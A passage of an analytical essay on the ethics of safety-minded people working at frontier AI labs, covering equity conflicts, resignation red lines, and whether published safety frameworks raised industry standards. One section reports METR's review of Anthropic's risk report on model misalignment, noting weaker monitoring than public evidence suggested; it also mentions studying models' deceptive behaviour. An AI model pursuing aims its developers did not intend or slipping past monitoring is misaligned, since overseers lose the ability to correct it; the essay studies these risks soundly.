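He was reluctant to accept the last one and doubted that it should apply at all where extinction is possible. If many people reasoned this way, opponents of a harmful organisation could make up a large part of its staff.

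Lawrence accepted that such cases could exist but guessed that fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined a lab citing safety concerns had ever been in one. High pay and status already attract too many applicants. Safety work tends to drift towards whatever helps the company commercially, and people who plan to use their influence later keep finding reasons to wait. Few of them set conditions in advance for resigning, and he doubted that many who do would keep to them.

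As a remedy, Ben suggested that before joining, an employee could publish a list of red lines and appoint three outsiders to meet every quarter. If two of the three said it was time to quit, the employee would quit. Lawrence doubted that candidates would agree to this or that companies would hire those who did, but thought it was worth testing. The proposal is good because it takes the decision away from the person whose judgement the job may have affected. It would also help show which employees really are pushing against their institution.

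They also disagreed about what else these people could do. Lawrence pointed out that independent groups that test AI systems struggle to hire. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 200 safety and policy researchers in total, and thought there were too few outside organisations to take them all. For most, the alternative would be an ordinary job at another technology company.

One reader objected that both debaters had ignored the risk that a less careful lab may take the lead if safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful one. The reader compared such people to the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a Nazi atomic bomb. The comparison also supports the other side because, as the reader acknowledged, the Nazis turned out to be far from building one.

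William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He thinks anyone racing to build AGI should write down in advance when they would stop, and keep checking how close their rivals are. He considers leaving the safest default for people who can no longer keep to their own principles inside an organisation.

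Saunders's own experience shows a downside of leaving. When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, he and several colleagues argued that it should promise not to release its most dangerous models until it had reduced the risk, and it did. He later resigned, and many or all of the others who had spoken up left too. Objectors who stay may lend the company respectability, but if they all leave, it may not make another promise like that one.

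### Equity

Many AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to buy them). After Carlsmith announced his move, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting equity, since his work might show that further training of Claude was unsafe, and saying so would then cost him a great deal of money.

Carlsmith agreed that the equity created a real conflict of interest. Equity can distort what people believe about safety, and even someone who sees the danger clearly may prefer what is best for shareholders. Refusing it would help with both problems and show outsiders that he was not biased in this way. But he decided to accept it for the time being. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he also mentioned his own freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He said he might give up the equity after learning more about his role.

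Another Anthropic employee wrote that their equity had never seemed to affect their decisions to argue for things that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee admitted to many other biases, from colleagues, a secure and prestigious job and the appeal of being an insider, but thought that equity added very little. That may be right, but having other biases is a poor reason to keep one that the company could remove.

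Giving the money away only partly solves the problem. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity. Someone who does this gains less personally if the company prospers, but still has a reason to want a high share price, because the charities would get more.

Carlsmith set out several other policies. Companies could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. They could also expect safety staff to accept much lower pay, but fewer good researchers might then choose safety work. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash looks like the best of these for a company that won't change everyone's pay. But it wouldn't address the largest conflict of interest, because the company's leaders have the most equity and the most influence.

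For that reason, Saunders wants people with no conflict of interest to take part in any decision that risks a disaster. He would not leave such a decision even to the people who worked hardest to make a system safe, because it is hard to put years into something and still think critically about how it could go wrong.

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. Saunders reports that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars in shares they had already earned if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current staff, and began to withdraw them only after they became public and the company came under pressure. The agreements weakened one of the better reasons for safety-minded people to work at a lab, which is that they can resign in protest, because a resignation does little good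 if the person who resigns can't afford to explain it.

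## Whether safety-minded labs raise the industry's standards

A careful lab could make the world safer without building the most powerful system, if its conduct led other developers to take more care. Employers affect one another similarly, since what one factory pays can change what the factory next door has to pay. The nonworseness claim leaves out most such effects because it covers only deals that leave everyone else unharmed, but a safety-minded lab relies on its influence on other developers.

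### Deals and norms

Arneson (2013), in *Exploitation and outcome*, tries to settle a conflict between the common view that people ought always to do whatever would bring about the best outcome and the common view that exploiting someone is wrong even when it would do so. Arneson's solution is a multi-level theory, which separates the question of which act has the best result from the question of which rules people should learn and enforce. An act that would have done some good on its own may then be wrong under a rule that works well overall.

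Suppose most factories in a town pay $6 an hour because people disapprove of paying less. A new owner hires someone who had no job and pays her $3. Both of them gain, and at first nobody loses. But if the other owners notice that he got away with it and cut their own wages, their workers may lose far more than his worker gained. Similarly, an owner who pays $6 in a town where everyone else pays $3 might lead the others to raise their wages.

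For AI, this reasoning could count for or against a safety-minded lab. A lab that takes expensive precautions may lead people to expect them of every developer. But even if its own models never hurt anybody, a lab that enters a dangerous field for admirable reasons may weaken the useful norm that nobody should build what they believe could kill everyone.

In *Exploitation and Consequentialism* (2016), Ruth Sample concludes that Arneson's account may be coherent but doesn't adequately explain why exploitation is wrong. One reason to agree is that the worker paid $3 seems to have a complaint even if no other employer hears about her wage. A defender of AI labs can accept this, because the claim that a lab raises standards is about results and doesn't depend on what makes exploitation wrong.

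Another argument for forbidding unfair deals is strategic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rescuer who has no competitors. If he isn't allowed to charge an exorbitant price, he may offer a reasonable one rather than lose the business. The argument fails in a highly competitive market, where sellers can't afford to offer better terms. AI developers compete hard, so a developer might lose its place at the frontier if it alone were bound by such a norm. Binding all of them would leave their relative positions much as they were.

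### How pay rose in Indonesian factories

In the 1990s, campaigners attacked brands such as Nike over conditions in the Indonesian factories that made their shoes and clothes. The American government also pressed Indonesia, which contributed to a doubling of the minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse (2004) found in *Moving Up or Moving Out?* that the two together raised the pay of unskilled workers at the targeted plants by 50% after adjusting for inflation, and 100% before.

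Those figures don't show what the campaigners achieved, because the law would have raised wages without them. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, separated the two effects by comparing wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries. To use invented numbers, if pay rose by 50% at targeted plants and by 30% at similar untargeted plants, the campaigns could be credited with about 20 percentage points.

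The campaigns caused large real wage increases. They also led the targeted firms to invest less and earn smaller profits, and made the smaller plants more likely to close. But Harrison and Scorse's 2004 analysis found no significant effect on employment, because surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the jobs lost at plants that closed. The higher minimum wage, however, did reduce employment among unskilled workers. That partly supports Zwolinski's warning that regulation would eliminate jobs, though the warning apparently did not hold for the campaigns.

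This is good evidence that a low standard can rise without destroying the industry. It is weaker evidence that safety-minded labs raise standards, because the study included no employer that set an example for the others. Pay rose because outsiders threatened the reputations of companies that cared about their brands, and because a government raised the minimum wage. A factory that already paid well might have helped by showing that others could afford to do the same, but the study didn't test that.

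The same kind of study would also be hard to run on AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, they all watch one another, and new laws and public alarm reach most of them at about the same time. Researchers would have no comparison group like the few hundred ordinary factories that the campaigners ignored.

### How one lab could move the others

The simplest way for a lab to raise standards is by example. If it takes a precaution and stays in business, its rivals can no longer say that no lab can afford it, and critics and legislators have a specific measure to ask for. Labs can also check one another's work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal tests on the other's models. The companies tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to delay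 a release, but no law required either company to take part.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on competition for staff and customers. Competition for staff seems more promising, because many AI researchers worry about catastrophe. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. Losing such people gives a company a reason to treat the next ones better, but it also leaves fewer people there to argue for caution.

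Businesses that buy access to a model mostly want it to be reliable and to keep their data private. They gain almost nothing by paying extra to make a man-made pandemic less likely, since each bears only a tiny share of that risk. Competition for customers should therefore improve reliability much more than protection against disasters.

Customers do sometimes reward a company for its principles. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI quickly signed its own deal with the department. Some ChatGPT users left in protest, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. Within days, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added explicit limits on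 domestic surveillance.

That is probably the best example of a race to the top so far, because a rival tightened its terms soon after Anthropic had suffered for its own. It also resembles the Indonesian case, because the pressure came from public anger at a well-known brand. But the dispute was over how the government may use AI, so it doesn't show that customers would punish a company for weak protection against losing control of its models.

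Research spreads between labs with less publicity. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which traces the choices that shaped the leading AI companies, rates Constitutional AI as Anthropic's most consequential contribution and also its most underexploited. In its view, little was done to make the method an industry standard while there was still a chance. Other developers have used it anyway. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used a constitutional AI approach to train its V3 model, with the model grading its own answers to open-ended questions. But the method is also a cheap way to make a model more useful, and a rival that adopts a safety method for that reason may make faster progress without becoming more careful.

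Lobbying by a safety-minded lab can also raise or lower standards. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers over poor precautions before any disaster had happened. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of that power, and got some of them. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic was friendlier to regulation than its rivals, but it still helped weaken the bill. Amodei has since explained that the exact form of the risks was unclear at the time, so detailed rules might have been burdensome and missed the real dangers.

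A safety-minded lab can also lower standards just by taking part, because its presence makes the work more respectable and gives less careful companies an excuse. And the public may trust the whole industry more than it should because some of the people in it are visibly worried about safety.

In the earlier example, a careful lab's entry helps only if it raises its rivals' risk by less than about 3.3 percentage points. If competition alone raised that risk by 4 points, the lab's good influence on its rivals would have to lower it by at least 0.7 points.

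### Carlsmith's list, and what the actions cost

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm because frontier companies are unusually well placed to help in several ways. They can set an example of good practice and press others to follow it. They can study the most capable models, publish the results, and demonstrate frightening behaviour in those models. They can tell the public and officials what they know, argue for the right regulations and pauses, and end up, in his words, "freaking out at the right time and in the right way". They can also switch, at the right time, to having AI systems do a great deal of safety research.

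He is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things at a crippling cost to its business, which matters here because the items on the list vary widely in cost. Publishing a paper about a model's deceptive behaviour costs little and may even attract staff. Supporting a law costs more, but the law would bind every other developer too, whereas stopping while rivals continue could ruin the company.

Anthropic's record fits that pattern fairly well. It has published a lot of safety research and supported several laws. Its dispute with the Defense Department cost it government business, and it has postponed training its next model, though perhaps only until January. These steps were expensive, but none came close to crippling the company. Nobody yet knows what it would do if the right action threatened its survival, and Carlsmith himself wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the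 race if that were the right thing to do.

A reader of his post asked whether investors would let it. Another replied that, as of November 2024, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's board, so investors could not dismiss Amodei on their own. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first. So leaders who want to make a ruinous sacrifice for the public need the owners to tolerate it.

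### The safety framework

Among industry standards, safety frameworks offer the best test of these claims, because each company publishes its own and dates every version. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, building on an idea from ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Before an AI safety summit that November, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

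Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, produced only a draft by February, missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

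Anthropic was first, and its two main rivals followed within eight months. A practice that nobody had in the summer of 2023 became normal within two years. But the companies copied one another's exceptions as well as their promises. These are the main terms about stopping while others continue and about less careful rivals.

| | When the company would stop on its own | If rivals take fewer precautions |
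|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It delays certain highly capable models if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case for their safety | It treats its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to adopt them alone |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It halts further development at the highest level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, subject to conditions |
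| Google DeepMind (2025) | It releases a model that has reached a danger threshold only after an internal body approves the case for its safety | It said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI set itself three conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it must publicly admit that it is relaxing them, and its protections must remain stronger than the rival's. The last condition should prevent a complete race to the bottom, but standards could still fall a long way if the rival's were very low, since OpenAI would only have to stay slightly above them.

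These exceptions have widened over time. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind published its own clause about rivals in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. That order doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, since each had the same commercial reason to want such a clause. But if Anthropic's example helped to spread the frameworks, it may have helped to spread the exceptions too.

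### The charge that Anthropic weakened its promises

Critics had accused Anthropic of backing away from its commitments well before it rewrote its policy, and Carlsmith mentions two of their complaints. Anthropic was supposed to define the warning signs for its next level of danger by the time it trained models at the level below, and critics say it did not. It also narrowed its requirements for preventing model theft, so they no longer covered employees who already had access to the model. The change took effect in May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released the first model it applied to.

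Carlsmith hadn't looked into either complaint in detail and thought Anthropic's choices might have been reasonable. He worried about voluntary policies in general, because a company can revise one by the proper procedure just when it becomes burdensome.

He also discusses an older dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company now plainly pushes the frontier forward, though some early investors apparently understood that it had committed not to. If it did make that promise and break it, he thinks this counts against trusting its other promises. But Anthropic took costly steps to hold back at first, which suggests to him that it was genuinely reluctant and later changed its mind. That is different from breaking a promise, although the result was the same.

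The February 2026 rewrite went much further by dropping the general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, which was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, justified the change to *Time* magazine with the familiar argument that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

In exchange, the company promised to disclose more. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of planned safety work and for regular risk reports, and sets out how outsiders will review them.

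This exchange has some merit. A company that must stop once its model reaches a certain level has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't reached it. It can be more honest if it only has to describe the danger. A promise to stop is also worth little if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure.

But Kaplan's reply leaves out the old promise's influence on other companies. Even if a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved almost nothing, the promise to pause gave them something to match, and in Seoul 16 of them made a similar promise. Arneson's concern applies here, because an act can be harmless in itself and still weaken a norm that was doing some good. Since the Seoul signatories set their own limits, any of them can now rewrite its framework as Anthropic did without formally breaking its word.

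There is no clear sign yet that other labs have followed Anthropic. In November 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy* cited OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that were both older than Anthropic's rewrite. Both companies had less need to change anything because they had already given themselves room to relax their safeguards.

### Whether the frameworks changed what companies do

The frameworks seem to have affected some decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several developers added safeguards that year after their tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help amateurs make biological weapons.

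Those protections probably wouldn't have appeared so quickly without written policies that required them. It is less certain that OpenAI's protections depended on Anthropic's example. By mid-2025, OpenAI's own framework was a year and a half old, and the two companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time.

The frameworks are weak as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores first published in December 2025 ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had stated numerically how much risk they would accept or what level of capability would make them pause development. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve even the best framework considerably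 by copying one another, but it would still lack nearly half of what the assessors wanted.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other five companies grades in the D range. Anthropic had the highest overall score, which supports its claim to be more careful than its rivals. But no company scored above a D on preparing for extinction-level risks. If there is a race to the top on safety, the gap between the first three companies and the rest suggests that some companies have not joined it.

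Companies also keep easy promises better than hard ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, using only what they had disclosed. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, ahead of the company that presents itself as the most safety-minded. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they kept secret, but the public had no way to check.

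### What METR found

Anthropic's new emphasis on disclosure was tested in October 2026, when METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophe was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training.

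METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review supports Anthropic's claim to raise standards but weakens its claim to build safely. Few companies give outsiders enough access to produce such an embarrassing assessment, and if more do, rivals will find it harder to refuse that access. But if Anthropic's models have been safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, its precautions haven't yet been tested on the kind of system that justified founding the company, and a rival that copied them exactly would have no good reason to feel safe either.

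### Law, public pressure and example

Voluntary frameworks have helped shape laws. GovAI says they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any significant change. This made a practice Anthropic started a legal duty for its competitors, including some that might otherwise have given it up. But the law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. A few weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

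It is harder to say how much of this legislation Anthropic caused. It endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it, which made it harder for other companies to argue that the bill was unworkable for the industry. But the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, and he drew on a report by experts the governor appointed after vetoing that earlier bill. California might well have passed something similar without Anthropic's support.

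In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wants the government to regulate frontier models as it does aircraft, by requiring a qualified outside body to test them before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release over any of these risks, but the law would have to prevent it from favouring particular companies. Amodei also said that the most powerful systems might at some point, perhaps soon, need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials.

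Amodei was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers coming round to positions it had argued for over several years. He also thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, proved that frontier AI matters to national security. Policymakers and rivals may therefore have changed their minds because of the danger rather than Anthropic's arguments, which makes the shift weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence.

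Anthropic built the model that provided this proof. That supports its old prediction that only people working with the most powerful systems could produce convincing evidence of their danger, but it also means that a safety-minded lab helped create the emergency it then asked governments to deal with. If another company would have built a similar model a few months later, Anthropic gave the world an earlier and perhaps better warning; otherwise, it warned of a danger it had introduced itself.

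The Trump administration has since obtained its own voluntary commitments from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

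The accord's provision for outside auditors is close to one Anthropic had already written into its policy in February, and Amodei had called for compulsory outside tests in June. Both may have influenced the accord. But a president can get companies to sign an agreement for reasons that have little to do with a competitor's example, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic's example or the president's influence mattered more. The earlier promises to the Biden administration are a reason to wait and see which companies hire an auditor and what they let the auditor examine.

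The table sets out how much credit a safety-minded lab can plausibly claim for each change. The judgements in the last column are inferences.

| Change | Other causes at work | Anthropic's likely share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | METR's idea, the British government's request, the Seoul promises | Substantial for the timing and form, smaller for whether they would exist at all |
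| State disclosure laws | Legislators, expert advice, other campaigners | Some, mostly by weakening the industry's opposition |
| Limits in OpenAI's military contract | Public anger and departing customers | Large, since the anger came from comparing the two companies |
| The White House accord | Federal pressure and growing alarm about AI | Unknown |

Anthropic's clearest successes came when someone outside the industry used its example against a rival. Campaigners and legislators can demand more when one company has already shown that more is possible, so a safety-minded lab is more useful than the Indonesian study alone would suggest. Its influence also depends on people it doesn't control. This gives the lab a particular reason to keep its precautions when rivals relax theirs, because outsiders would otherwise have no better example to cite.
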